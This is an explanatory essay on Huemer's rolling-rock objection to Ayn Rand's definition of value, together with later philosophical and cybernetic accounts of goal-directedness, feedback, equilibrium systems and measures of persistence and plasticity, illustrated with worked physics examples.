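# The rolling-rock objection: how goals differ from mere results

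## Rand's definition of value and the objection from the rolling rock

The rolling-rock objection concerns what it takes for behaviour to have a goal. The American philosopher Michael Huemer raised it in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* against the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand (1905–1982). Rand had tried to derive ethics from the fact that living things act to stay alive, and she explained this "acting to" by what their actions result in. Huemer replied that a rock rolling downhill also has results, so on Rand's explanation the rock would have values too. Neither of them believes that rocks have values, so something in the explanation must be replaced, but it is hard to say with what.

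The difficulty matters even to readers with no interest in Rand. Anything a thing does has many results, and people ordinarily count few or none of them as goals. A woman who walks to a well comes back with water, but she also wears down her shoes, startles some birds and leaves footprints. All of these are results, meaning things her behaviour brings about, whether wanted or not. Only the water is a goal, meaning a result that the behaviour is directed at and that does not merely follow from it. Philosophers call an explanation teleological (from the Greek *telos*, "end") when it explains something by the goal it serves. The woman's goal is easy to identify because she had the water in mind when she set out. But people also speak of goals where there is no mind, as when they say that a plant turns its leaves in order to catch the sun, and there the line between the goal and the other results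 is much less clear.

### The definition and its footnote

Rand set out her account of value in *The Objectivist Ethics*, a paper she read at a University of Wisconsin symposium in February 1961. In it she argues for the moral part of Objectivism, her name for her philosophy as a whole. This part is a form of ethical egoism, the view that each person should act in his own interest. She begins by asking what values are, and answers that a value is "that which one acts to gain and/or keep."

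Rand defines value only by pursuit, which differs somewhat from the word's ordinary meaning. People usually use "someone's values" to mean the things he thinks are good, and "a value", without saying whose, to mean something that is good. Huemer gives the example of an alcoholic who acts to get another drink. The drink may be very bad for him, and he may know it, but it is still a value for him if Rand's definition is taken literally.

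Rand defines value in terms of pursuit, and she immediately adds that only something able to act toward a goal can have values. Whether sunlight is a value for a fern therefore depends on whether the fern acts to gain sunlight or sunlight merely reaches it as a result of how it grows.

Rand's definition of value had to cover plants such as the fern. She wanted facts about a living thing to settle what it ought to do, and she thought that most earlier moralists had based ethics on the wishes of God, society or the individual. If only creatures with desires had values, her own ethics would rest on wishes too. She therefore argued that values begin with life itself, because she held that living things must act to stay in existence and inanimate matter need not. Human morality, in her view, is the special case of an organism that survives by reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's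 *Ayn Rand* (2010) lists among the points central to her ethics that values are a phenomenon of life and not just of human life. Rand similarly wrote in an April 1961 letter to the philosopher John Hospers, published as *To John Hospers* (1961), that man's right to exist for his own sake derives from the nature of "all living organisms" and not merely from the nature of man.

So Rand needed an account of value that doesn't require a mind. She says of a plant that "Nourishment, water, sunlight are the values its nature has set it to seek." She extends the point to simpler functions, such as an amoeba taking in food and the circulation of the blood, which continues during sleep. In her account, the organism produces all this activity itself, and all of it is "directed to a single goal," which is to keep the organism alive.

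Rand explains in a footnote that the automatic functions of living organisms are goal-directed in the sense that, by their nature, they "result in the preservation of an organism's life." She does not mean that the organism has a purpose, as the woman at the well does, because she reserves the word "purposive" for the actions of a consciousness. She also does not mean to imply that "insentient" nature, that is, nature without sensation, contains some principle that draws things toward their ends.

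Huemer suspects that Rand added the footnote later, to answer an objection. Either way, it was prudent, because it means she doesn't have to attribute intentions to an amoeba. But she now has to rely on the word "result" for everything she previously relied on "goal" to convey.

### Rock, cloud and mud

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, only a few professional philosophers have taken Rand's work seriously. Huemer, however, went through the essay in forty-seven numbered comments, and he was not hostile to her politics. In *Why Ayn Rand?* (Cato Unbound, 2010), he asks how best to defend freedom and objects to doing so by deriving individual rights from the essay's theory.

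Huemer's critique opens by reconstructing Rand's argument in thirteen steps. The rolling rock appears in the fifth of his eight objections, which concerns the step that every living thing acts to maintain its life for its own sake. He sees two possible meanings of "acts to" in this step.

Rand could be read as saying that living things have real aims built into them, though she disclaims this reading in a footnote. Huemer thinks the view is false. Aristotle's physics and biology, which explained natural change by the ends it served, were refuted long ago, and Huemer holds that only conscious beings with intentions aim at anything.

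The footnote itself offers the alternative, which can be called "the result reading", that behaviour has a goal simply by having that result. Huemer raises two objections to it. The first is that living things bring about much more than their own survival. Animals produce body heat, and organisms of every kind produce copies of their genes, sometimes dying in the process. He notes in a later comment that stinging a person kills a bee. Rand had said that an organism's life was its single goal, but if having a result is all there is to having a goal, body heat is as good a candidate as life.

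A rock rolling downhill gains kinetic energy, which is the energy a body has because it is moving and equals half the body's mass times the square of its speed. If a ten-kilogram rock speeds up from two metres per second to six, its kinetic energy rises from 20 joules to 180, leaving aside the energy of its spin. This increase is a result of the rolling, so on the result reading it is also a goal of the rolling, and the rock acts to gain kinetic energy. Since Rand defines a value as whatever one acts to gain or keep, kinetic energy is then a value for the rock.

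Huemer's example is well chosen because the rock literally gains kinetic energy as it rolls, so the word "gain" in Rand's definition gives no grounds for rejecting it. One could extend the example to what happens at the foot of the hill, where the rock comes to rest and loses that energy. Rest is also a result of its rolling down, as are a lower altitude and a strip of flattened grass, so by the same reasoning the rock must value these too.

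An argument of this form is called a *reductio ad absurdum*. It refutes a claim by drawing an absurd consequence from it, so it works only against someone who agrees that the consequence is absurd. A few philosophers would accept something like the consequence in the case of the rock, but Rand could not, because she says in the essay that only a living entity can have goals. The Ayn Rand Institute also reprints her remark that material objects as such "have neither value nor disvalue." Her followers agree. In *The Biological Basis of Teleological Concepts*, a book that builds on Rand's theory of value, Harry Binswanger uses a rock falling down a hillside to illustrate animism, the habit of seeing conscious purpose everywhere in nature. An animist may think that the rock is striving to reach the valley because it will feel more at home there. Binswanger writes that people stop explaining rocks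 and storm clouds in this way when they learn better.

Huemer gives his own example of a storm cloud whose rain makes the ground muddy. If a result is enough for a goal, then the cloud's raining is goal-directed, and its goal is mud. Unlike the rock, which at least ends up with more of something for a while, the cloud gains nothing, since the mud is on the plain and the cloud is used up in making it. So the result reading does not even require that the thing with the goal gain anything, or still exist when the goal is reached.

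A defender of Rand might point to her statement that the functions of an organism are actions "generated by the organism itself." Huemer says that he does not know what this means. An amoeba's internal state, together with what impinges on it, determines what it does, but a rock's mass and molecular structure likewise determine whether it sinks in water or breaks under a hammer, and a computer's state determines how it responds to its inputs. The phrase may mean somewhat more than he allows. Gravity pulls the rock down the hill, whereas the amoeba moves on energy from food it has already taken in. This is a real physical difference, but it does not seem to be the difference between having a goal and lacking one. A clockwork toy also runs on energy stored inside it, and if it drives off a table, nobody concludes that reaching the floor was its goal.

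The other phrase is in the footnote, where Rand speaks of actions "whose nature is such" that they preserve life. That would exclude flukes, as when a man trips and so escapes a falling branch. But the rock doesn't speed up by a fluke. Any heavy, roundish object released on a steep enough slope will speed up, because of the kind of thing it is.

### Five cases

Binswanger divides the subject in a way that is useful even to those who reject his answer. In his scheme, conscious actions, such as a dog's chasing a rabbit, can be purposeful because the animal has an "end-in-view," while inanimate processes have no goals. Between these are what he calls vegetative actions, which living things carry out without guidance from consciousness, such as the healing of a wound. He thinks the whole problem of teleology centers on vegetative actions. Most of the quarrel between Rand and Huemer does too,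 since they disagree about the plant and not about the rock. A few fixed examples from across this range, including some machines, will help show what any proposed answer implies.

The first example is a rock rolling downhill. It gains kinetic energy and loses height, and if a tree stump stops it halfway down, it stays there.

A ball in a bowl is harder to dismiss. When released from the rim, it rolls back and forth in smaller and smaller swings as friction drains its energy, until it settles at the bottom. If someone nudges it, it returns to the same place, and it will settle there from any starting point inside the bowl. Gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl explain all of this, though an observer who knew no physics might well say that the ball was trying to get to the bottom.

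In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes an electrical circuit, which turns on a heater. As the room warms, the strip bends back and breaks the circuit. The results include a room that stays near a set temperature, say 20 degrees, and an electricity bill. The person who designed the device and the person who chose the setting both had goals, but that doesn't settle whether any of those goals belongs to the thermostat.

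A plant on a windowsill bends toward the light because cells on the shaded side of the stem lengthen more than cells on the lit side. As a result, it catches more sunlight and also casts a longer shadow across the sill. Rand's theory must account for cases like this. She mentions plants that can grow out from under a rock to reach the sun, and she lists sunlight among a plant's values, but in Huemer's view the plant doesn't aim at anything.

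The last case is a person who fetches a glass of water. She is thirsty, believes there is water in the kitchen, and goes there. If the kitchen tap is dry, she will probably try the one in the bathroom. Huemer and Rand would both say that her goal is the water and not the creak of the floorboards on the way, although the creak is equally a result of her walking.

An adequate account of goals must identify which of the five cases have goals at all and, where there is a goal, distinguish it from the other results. The rock is a problem for the result reading on the first requirement, and body heat is a problem on the second. Philosophers and scientists have added conditions to "it has this result", and the following sections test each condition on the same five cases. For each one, the questions are which cases it excludes, which it lets in by mistake, and what a person must give up to accept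 it.

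## The steps of the argument and what they prove

Huemer compresses the argument about the rock into a single sentence. With its steps separated, it looks like this:

1. Any result of a thing's action is something the thing acts to gain or keep.
2. Whatever a thing acts to gain or keep is a value for it.
3. A rock's rolling downhill results in the rock's having more kinetic energy.
4. So the rock acts to gain kinetic energy (from 1 and 3).
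5. So kinetic energy is a value for the rock (from 2 and 4).

The argument is valid, so if its premises are true, its conclusion must be too. Line 1 is the result reading, and line 2 is Rand's definition. A reader must either accept that rocks have values or deny a premise.

Line 3 is ordinary physics. Giving up her definition of value wouldn't help Rand, because one step earlier, line 4 already says that the rock acts to gain something, and she holds that only living things can have goals. So she has to drop the result reading, or at least add something to it.

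### Too many things with goals, too many goals for each thing

If we treat goals as mere results, we make two separate errors. We attribute goals to things that have none, such as the rock, and we attribute too many goals to an animal, including body heat and copies of its genes.

These errors damage different parts of Rand's case. If a rock has values, then values don't exist only for living things. If an animal acts to produce body heat in the same sense in which it acts to stay alive, then it is false that its own life is the only thing a living thing pursues for its own sake. Rand doesn't state that second claim, but Huemer had to add it when he reconstructed her argument, because she can't conclude that life is the only ultimate value without it.

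Some of the surplus goals are bizarre. Huemer mentions the male praying mantis, which the female eats when he mates, to show that animals sometimes act in ways that kill them. On the result reading, being eaten is also one of the male's goals, because it is a result of his mating.

Correcting one error leaves the other in place. If Rand limited line 1 to living things, the rock, the ball in the bowl and the thermostat would no longer have goals, but the plant on the windowsill would still have its long shadow as a goal, just as it has the sunlight. If she instead kept line 1 for everything but allowed each action only one goal, such as its last result, the rock would still have the goal of lying still at the bottom, and the goal of the person who fetches water might be a dirty glass in the sink.

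The surplus of goals seems to be the harder of the two problems, and Rand's defenders accept that they need to solve it. In a 1977 letter to the philosopher Robert Nozick, published on the blog Check Your Premises, Binswanger assumed that a theory must separate an action's goal from its "mere effects."

### What a rolling rock gains

Line 3 is the safest premise. Working through it with numbers shows how many other results could just as well be called the rock's goal.

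Let the rock be a uniform solid sphere with a mass of 100 kilograms. It starts from rest and rolls without slipping to the foot of a hill 20 metres below. The energy available from the drop is the mass times the strength of gravity times the height:

100 × 9.81 × 20 = 19,620 joules

OpenStax's *11.1 Rolling Motion*, part of a university physics textbook, explains why all of this can become kinetic energy. When an object rolls without slipping, the point that touches the ground is momentarily at rest, so friction there takes no energy from the object. If air resistance and bumps are also negligible, the object's total energy stays the same all the way down.

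The kinetic energy has a part due to forward motion, ½mv², and a part due to spin, ½Iω². Here m is the mass, v the forward speed and ω the rate of spin. I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set the body turning, and for a uniform sphere of radius r it equals ⅖mr². Rolling without slipping also fixes the rate of spin at v/r. The radius then cancels, and the spin energy comes to ⅕mv²:

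total kinetic energy = ½mv² + ⅕mv² = 7/10 mv²

Of the 19,620 joules, five sevenths, about 14,014, therefore goes into forward motion, and two sevenths, about 5,606, goes into spin. This gives the sphere a speed of about 16.7 metres per second at the foot of the hill. A different shape would divide the energy differently. In OpenStax's example of a wheel rolling into a basin on Mars, the energy is split equally because nearly all the wheel's mass is at its rim. If the hill had no friction, the sphere would slide without turning, and all the energy would go into forward motion.

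So "kinetic energy" covers two results, and on the result reading the rock acts to gain both. It also ends up 20 metres lower, with 19,620 joules less potential energy, the energy it had because of its height. On a real hill it would also make a noise, warm the ground and flatten a shrub. If these took a tenth of the energy, the rock would reach the bottom with 17,658 joules, and the other 1,962 joules would go into the soil, the air and the shrub. Rand's definition covers keeping as well as gaining. In the ideal case the sum of kinetic and potential energy never changes, so the rock would also be acting to keep that sum constant.

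The gain in kinetic energy is also temporary, because the rock starts and ends at rest. By the end, almost all of the 19,620 joules has become heat. Whether the rolling results in more kinetic energy therefore depends on when the observer stops measuring, and someone who watched until the end would have better grounds for saying that the rock acts to warm the field.

The amount also depends on the frame of reference, which is what the observer treats as standing still. If a driver crosses the level ground at a steady 16.7 metres per second (about 60 kilometres an hour) in the direction the rock will take, the rock at the top of the hill is moving backward at that speed relative to her car and has 14,014 joules of kinetic energy. When the rock reaches the level ground, it is moving at the same speed as the car, so only the 5,606 joules from its spin remain. By her measurements, the rock loses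 about 8,400 joules of kinetic energy as it rolls down the hill. Her figures are as correct as those of someone standing in the field.

None of this rescues the result reading, because Huemer could add "relative to the ground" to line 3 or replace the kinetic energy with the flattened shrub, which is flat for the driver too. It also doesn't show that kinetic energy could never be a goal. A sprinter aims at speed relative to the track, and she wants it only until she reaches the finish line. Her intentions determine which speed counts and when, but nothing in the rock's motion does this, or sets kinetic energy apart from the noise and the lost height.

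### Attempts to keep the rock out

The quickest reply to Huemer is that a rock only moves, whereas "acts to gain" requires action. Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, gives this reply some support by tracing Rand's concept of value to the observation of intentional action, such as lifting a cup in order to drink. But if only intentional action counts, the concept excludes the fern and the amoeba as well as the rock, and Moen notes that Rand applies it to all of biology.

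Rand also uses "action" much more broadly elsewhere. In passages on causality that the Ayn Rand Institute reprints, she writes that "All actions are caused by entities" and traces all motion, even that of a floating speck of dust, to the identities of the things involved. In *The Objectivist Ethics* she imagines an indestructible robot that "moves and acts" but, she says, could have no goals. So a thing can act, as she uses the word, without having a goal. The philosopher David Kelley, whose version of her argument Moen quotes, says that rocks and rivers "act mechanically in response to outside forces." He contrasts these with organisms, which initiate their own action. That contrast may be important, but it adds something to the result reading, and anyone who needs it has granted that results alone are not enough.

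Another reply relies on the footnote's phrase about actions "whose nature is such" that they preserve life. On this reading, a goal is a result that a kind of behaviour reliably produces. This is an improvement in one respect, because behaviour can then have a goal it fails to reach. If a plant bends toward a window just before someone draws the curtain, it catches no extra light, but light can still be its goal because bending of that kind usually brings light.

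But the rock's gain in speed is not accidental, so the phrase does not exclude it. Requiring reliability doesn't reduce the surplus of goals either, since the plant's shadow lengthens as regularly as its supply of light increases. The requirement would also deny goals to anyone who usually fails. An angler who catches nothing nine days out of ten is still trying to catch fish, even though his fishing reliably results in wet boots and an empty bucket.

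The best defence of Rand's text is that Huemer mistook a description for a definition. The wording in the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Goal-Directed Action* fits this defence. The footnote concerns the term "goal-directed" as applied to physical phenomena, such as an organism's automatic functions. Rand uses the term "in this context" to "designate the fact" that those functions preserve life. She makes no claim there about results in general, so she never asserts line 1 of the argument.

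This reading of the footnote seems fair, but it leaves a gap in Rand's argument. If "goal-directed" is only a label for functions that preserve an organism's life, then rocks lack goals because of how she has chosen to use a word. Saying that the heartbeat has life as its goal would mean only that the heartbeat preserves life. To get from there to the claim that life is a value for the organism, Rand needs a principle that connects results with values. If the principle covers results in general, it is the same as line 1, and the rock objection applies again. If it covers only the preservation of life, it excludes body heat and gene copies only by naming the preferred result in advance, and a critic can ask why life should be the exception. Huemer comments that once Rand has made the concession in the footnote, she is no longer saying anything distinctive about living things.

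### From "A causes B" to "B is good"

Suppose someone found the missing condition, so that life came out as the goal of a fern's activity and kinetic energy did not come out as the goal of a rock's. Huemer would still have a complaint, and this one doesn't depend on rocks. He charges Rand with sliding from the claim that A causes B to the claim that B is good. With her definitions written in, the passage he has in mind goes roughly as follows:

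- An organism's functions result in the continuation of its life.
- So its life is the goal of those functions (in the footnote's sense of "goal").
- So its life is a value for it (in her defined sense of "value").
- So its life is good, and it ought to act for the sake of it.

The two middle lines only redescribe the first in Rand's terms. The last line makes a new claim that the earlier lines don't support. The jump is easy to miss because "value" in everyday speech often means something good. Huemer thinks Rand's attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is" rests entirely on this equivocation, the use of one word in two senses within an argument. Rand concludes that "the fact that a living entity is, determines what it ought to do."

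An alcoholic clearly has the goal of getting a drink, but reaching it may still be bad for him, so the charge is separate from the problem of the rock. Huemer makes a similar point with biology. He argues that if organisms' actions showed what is good in the way Rand supposes, people would have to conclude from evolutionary biology that the ultimate good is to make as many copies of their genes as possible.

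Moen partly defends Rand. He says she uses two definitions of value, a descriptive one (what a being in fact pursues) and a normative one (what it has reason to pursue), and regards the second as a development of the first. If so, she may not have been careless with the word. But she still needs a reason for moving from the first to the second, and Moen doesn't think biology provides one. He accepts that values depend on life and that life depends on the pursuit of values, but says both could be true without life being the ultimate value. On his reading, Rand fills the gap with a choice to live, which comes before morality and which a person may decline to make.

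In her later essay "Causality Versus Duty," Rand writes that every "must" depends on a goal that someone has chosen. Huemer, in Cato Unbound's *Instrumentalist Egoism* (2010), takes this to suggest that nature contains no ends at all. If he is right, human beings get their ultimate goal by choosing it, and the goals of ferns and amoebas do very little to support her ethics.

The philosopher Roderick Long defends Rand's appeal to natural ends and tries to close the gap without relying on a choice. In *Biology and Interests* (Cato Unbound, 2010), he concedes that "good for X" does not normally give anyone else a reason to act, since people need not care what is good for a virus. But he argues that a person who recognises that she herself is X can't coherently see something as good for her and fail to value it. He compares this to saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it is," which is odd,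 although the same remark about someone else's belief makes sense.

Long's argument may succeed in getting from "this is good for me" to "I have to regard this as good." Huemer's objection concerns an earlier step, from "my body's functions result in this" to "this is good for me." For that step, Long appeals to the idea that life gives the notion of an interest its content, so he is again relying on natural teleology, which Huemer believes science has refuted.

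### How far the refutation reaches

In Cato Unbound's *Clarifying What Hardly Anyone Would Find Plausible* (2010), Huemer describes the inference he objects to as starting from the fact that living things can cease to exist and ending in egoism and free-market capitalism. The rock example refutes one step in this long inference by showing that having a result is not enough for having a goal. Having a result could still be part of having a goal. Being unmarried, for example, is part of being a bachelor, though it is not enough to make someone a bachelor.

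Huemer's further claim, that the plant has no goals either, does not follow from the case of the rock. He reaches it by rejecting two readings of "acts to", one based on natural ends and the other on bare results. If no other reading were possible, he would have shown that plants lack goals. But "the plant acts to gain light" might also mean that its bending results in light and meets some further condition, perhaps about how the plant responds to obstacles or why it bends. Huemer rejects the conditions he finds in Rand's essay but gives no general argument that every other condition must fail.

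## Persistence under disturbance and feedback control

One candidate for the missing condition is how a thing responds to obstacles. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James compared iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly toward a magnet, but if someone covers the magnet with a card, they press against the card and never move around its edge. Romeo also goes straight toward Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way around. Romeo's goal stays fixed while his path changes with the circumstances, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that reaches the magnet only if nothing happens to block it.

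James thought that choosing means to an end was a sign of mind. Many later writers also looked at how a system responds to obstacles, but they defined a goal without mentioning mind, as a result that the system still reaches when something disturbs it. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines the two abilities they usually require. A system is persistent if it corrects for disturbances and so stays on course for a result, and it is plastic if it reaches the result from different starting points or by different routes. His example is a falcon, which heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course when the prey moves.

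The proposal helps considerably to avoid counting too many results as goals. The thirsty woman tries the bathroom if the kitchen tap is dry, but if a new carpet stops the floor from creaking, she does nothing to bring the creak back.

### Error and correction

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a paper that explained goals in terms of negative feedback. A system has negative feedback when the error, meaning the gap between its present state and some other state, causes it to act in a way that reduces the error. A torpedo that steers by sound, for example, turns left when the noise of its target is louder on the left. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) describe a passing pod of whales that draws such a torpedo off course. The torpedo turns back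 toward the ship when the distraction ends.

This explanation doesn't require the future to act on the present, because the current difference in loudness causes the turn. It also allows for failure. Rosenblueth and his colleagues described a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, who tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth. His feedback works badly, so each correction overshoots, his hand swings more and more widely, and the water spills.

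But feedback doesn't seem to be necessary for having a goal. A snake may strike at a frog too fast to correct its aim on the way. Rosenblueth and his colleagues accepted that such a strike is purposeful, but reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour with feedback. According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the biologist Ernst Mayr thought that feedback often makes a goal-directed process more precise but is not what makes it goal-directed.

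In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite considered the range of circumstances in which behaviour would end in the same result, regardless of the mechanism behind the behaviour. The wider the range, the more plastic the behaviour. Romeo's behaviour is more plastic than that of James's filings because he can reach Juliet with or without a wall in the way, while the filings need a clear path to the magnet.

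Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), focused on how a response comes to match the circumstances. If dark clouds bring rain and also lead a man to take an umbrella, he stays dry on wet days and carries nothing on fine ones. His action matches the weather because the earlier state of the sky affects both. For Sommerhoff it matters that the two could have failed to match, since no law of physics stops a man from carrying an umbrella in sunshine.

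The American philosopher Ernest Nagel drew on all this work. His main example, retold in simplified form in Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), is the water in a mammal's blood. Water makes up about 90 per cent of the blood. The kidneys remove water from it and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change in ways that bring the proportion back toward 90 per cent. Unless something breaks down, it stays close to that level.

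### A test for what a system controls

The American control theorist William Powers turned the idea into a procedure in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). An observer guesses which quantity a system controls and calculates how much a disturbance would change that quantity if nothing opposed it. The observer then applies the disturbance and measures the change. If the quantity changes about as much as calculated, the system isn't controlling it, and the observer tries another guess. If it changes much less, the observer looks for whatever cancelled the disturbance. The observer also checks that the system can sense the quantity, for example by blocking the sensor to see whether control fails.

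The 100-kilogram rock that rolls down a 20-metre hill reaches the foot with 19,620 joules of kinetic energy. Suppose a rough patch halfway down takes 4,000 joules from it. The rock then arrives with 15,620 joules, as expected if nothing compensates for the loss. Its speed at the foot is about 14.9 metres per second instead of 16.7. The whole disturbance shows up in the result, so the rock doesn't control its kinetic energy, and on this proposal kinetic energy is not its goal.

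Now take a car with a cruise control set to 25 metres per second. On a certain hill, the car would slow by 10 metres per second if the throttle stayed where it was. The controller opens the throttle in proportion to the shortfall in speed, and each metre per second of shortfall makes it add enough power to raise the speed by 19. Engineers call this number the gain. If *d* is the loss that the hill would cause by itself, *K* the gain and *e* the shortfall that remains, then the remaining shortfall equals the loss minus the correction:

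e = d − Ke

e = d / (1 + K) = 10 / (1 + 19) = 0.5

So the car climbs at 24.5 metres per second. The shortfall of 0.5 produces a correction of 9.5, which cancels all but 0.5 of the 10 the car would otherwise have lost on the hill. A simple controller like this never removes the whole shortfall, because with no shortfall it would make no correction. A gain of 4 would leave a shortfall of 2 metres per second, and a gain of 99 would leave 0.1. But if the controller responds with a delay, a high gain can make the speed swing up and down, much as the patient's hand does.

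The test also separates the car's speed from its other results. On the hill the engine burns more fuel and makes more noise, and nothing brings either back to its old level. A thermostat makes up for an open window but not for a rise in the price of electricity, so it controls the temperature and not the bill. If someone turns a pot on the windowsill, the plant bends back toward the light. But if they shorten the plant's shadow by stacking books on the sill, the plant doesn't lean further to lengthen it.

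These answers are better than the ones the result reading gave, but they don't establish Rand's view that an organism's functions serve a single goal, its life. Each quantity that a body regulates, such as the water in its blood, is a separate goal by Powers's test. Body heat, one of Huemer's surplus results, also partly returns as a goal, because a mammal that shivers in the cold is keeping its temperature near a fixed level. Showing that all these goals serve the animal's life requires a further argument, since the test applies to them one at a time.

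### The equilibrium problem

The ball in the bowl is a more serious problem. It returns after every push and settles at the bottom from any starting point, so it is both persistent and plastic. Bedau uses the term "equilibrium system" for any system that tends toward a steady state in this way. He thinks some equilibrium systems have goals, including the one that regulates water in the blood, but that a marble in a bowl and a pendulum coming to rest do not. The equilibrium problem, as he calls it, is to find a condition that excludes such cases.

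The rolling rock raises the same problem. It doesn't maintain its kinetic energy against disturbances, but it does reach the valley floor from many places on the slope, and if a bump turns it aside, it usually rolls down by another route. A stump may stop it, but obstacles stop falcons too. The criteria of persistence and plasticity therefore rule out kinetic energy as the rock's goal but allow reaching the valley floor, which is also absurd. In some cases, even kinetic energy meets the criteria. A raindrop soon falls at a steady speed because air resistance balances its weight. If something briefly slows it, the resistance decreases and the drop returns to its old speed.

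Powers's test doesn't settle the matter on its own, because the observer has to calculate what a push would do to the ball "if nothing opposed it", and the answer depends on what he counts as opposition. If he includes the bowl's sloping sides in his calculation, the ball moves exactly as he predicts and seems to control nothing. If he leaves them out, the ball should have rolled away across the table, and the bowl has cancelled the push. The observer faces the same choice with the car, since a calculation that included the cruise control would predict 24.5 metres per second. Powers's demand for a sensor gives a reason to treat the two differently, because the car has a part that registers its speed, while no part of the bowl registers where the ball is. But the ball is then excluded because it lacks a sensor, not because it fails the test of persistence.

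Nagel rejected the view that every equilibrium system has a goal, because the label "goal-directed" would then apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. Bedau adds that a faulty system would count as directed at the wrong state, since it would be persistent and plastic toward whatever state its fault produced.

Another idea is that an equilibrium state counts as a goal only if people take an interest in it. Bedau replies that goals would then depend on humans existing, and that undiscovered organisms presumably have goals already. Caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl also doesn't give the marble and bowl a goal.

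Nagel's own solution was to require that the variables be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. The idea is that gravity and the shape of the bowl fix the force on the ball once its position is given, but no law of physics makes a kidney work harder when the blood contains more water. A damaged kidney might not respond at all. Okasha calls the requirement "somewhat obscure." Bedau finds it unclear which variables Nagel thinks must be independent and considers six readings.

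If a goal-directed system only needs any two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because air temperature changes the band's length and doesn't depend on gravity. Requiring two independent forces that restore equilibrium excludes this pendulum, but not Bedau's version with a magnet under a steel bob, where gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Requiring the restoring forces to coordinate with each other excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the water in the blood and not to each other.

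In a working system, the correction has to match the disturbance, so the restoring forces cannot be required to be independent of the disturbing ones. Nagel therefore revised his condition to ignore any match that the system's own organisation produces. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms regulate the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. No law of nature makes the two match without that connection. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble in the bowl. If someone shatters the bowl, pushes on the marble no longer meet a matching force, so that match also depended on how the system was built.

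This answer may be too quick. When the governor is removed, its arms remain and can take any position while the engine runs at any speed, but when the bowl breaks, no separate part remains that could have corrected the marble's position. Nagel could require such a part, which would exclude the marble and keep the governor. But the requirement would still admit some feedback loops that nobody regards as having a goal. Over hundreds of thousands of years, a warmer climate speeds up the chemical weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and so cools the planet. The rate of weathering and the temperature are distinct, and the link between them depends on rain and exposed rock, so the loop would meet the requirement, though few people would say that the rocks aim at a mild climate.

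Bedau's last reading requires the causal connection between disturbance and correction to be indirect. As a counterexample, he describes an absurd apparatus in which one pendulum hangs from another, a distant waterfall powers an electromagnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the length of a rubber band. The connections are very indirect, but the apparatus is still only a pendulum. Adding parts to a system doesn't seem to give it a goal. Bedau himself proposes that the ball's return to the bottom isn't a goal because it has no value for anyone.

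### Goals that nobody reaches

The equilibrium problem concerns systems that persist without having goals. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the opposite difficulty, that some behaviour has a goal even though nothing in the world could guide it there. Lee and McShea give his examples of people who look for the philosopher's stone or the Holy Grail. Unlike a torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship, these people can't follow a signal from the object they seek, because it doesn't exist.

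A defender of feedback could say that the signal need not come from the goal. An alchemist has some idea of what the philosopher's stone would do and compares each new substance with that idea. The error is the difference between what he finds and what he has in mind. This is a sensible account of the alchemist, but it puts the goal in his mind, and the proposal was supposed to explain goals without appealing to minds. Tugby notes that it is hard to see how simple systems could literally contain such representations.

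Scheffler's other difficulty concerns a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing comes out. Its crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but as far as anyone can observe, it also fits several other goals. Braithwaite's account needs a record of results reached in various circumstances, and this cat reaches none.

Tugby considers the obvious repair, which is to identify the cat's goal by what it would do. The cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, so the mouse is the goal. But as Scheffler had pointed out, the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it isn't waiting for cream. The repair also excludes some real goals. If, whenever a mouse appeared, the owner would offer the cat salmon, which it likes better, the cat would never catch the mouse, though it is waiting for one now. Tugby also discusses the philosopher Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey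 that regularly misjudges its strikes and wounds animals it is trying to kill, so that the repair would make wounding its goal.

Adding "unless something gets in the way" doesn't help much. The list of things that might get in the way is endless. If "something gets in the way" just means that the cat fails to catch the mouse, the repaired claim is only that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't. Philosophers have had the same trouble defining fragility by what would happen if someone struck the object. Tugby suggests that being goal-directed may be a basic property of some systems, which explains what they would do but can't be defined in terms of it. He may be right, but this doesn't by itself explain why the plant has the property and the rock lacks it.

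### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea postpone the search for a definition and measure the two abilities directly. For persistence they count the moves that bring something closer to its goal, and then correct for the moves that would have done so by chance:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Here N is the total number of moves, G is the number of moves toward the goal, and R is the share of moves that would go toward the goal if the thing moved at random. Something that always moves closer has a persistence of 1, and something that wanders at random has a persistence of about 0. Plasticity is 1 divided by the slope of a straight line fitted to a plot of path length against starting distance from the goal. If every path is as short as possible, the slope and the plasticity are both 1. Longer detours give a steeper line and a lower plasticity.

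Lee and McShea first applied the measures to recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of a chemical that attracts it rose steadily from one end to the other. The bacteria swim in a straight line, tumble into a random new direction and swim again. Their runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position along the channel every half second. In one typical stretch, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (about 52.3 per cent) went toward the higher concentration. With R at one half, this gives a persistence of 0.045, and most of the channel gave values around 0.04. Plasticity was 0.714 for one finishing line and 0.502 for another further up the channel.

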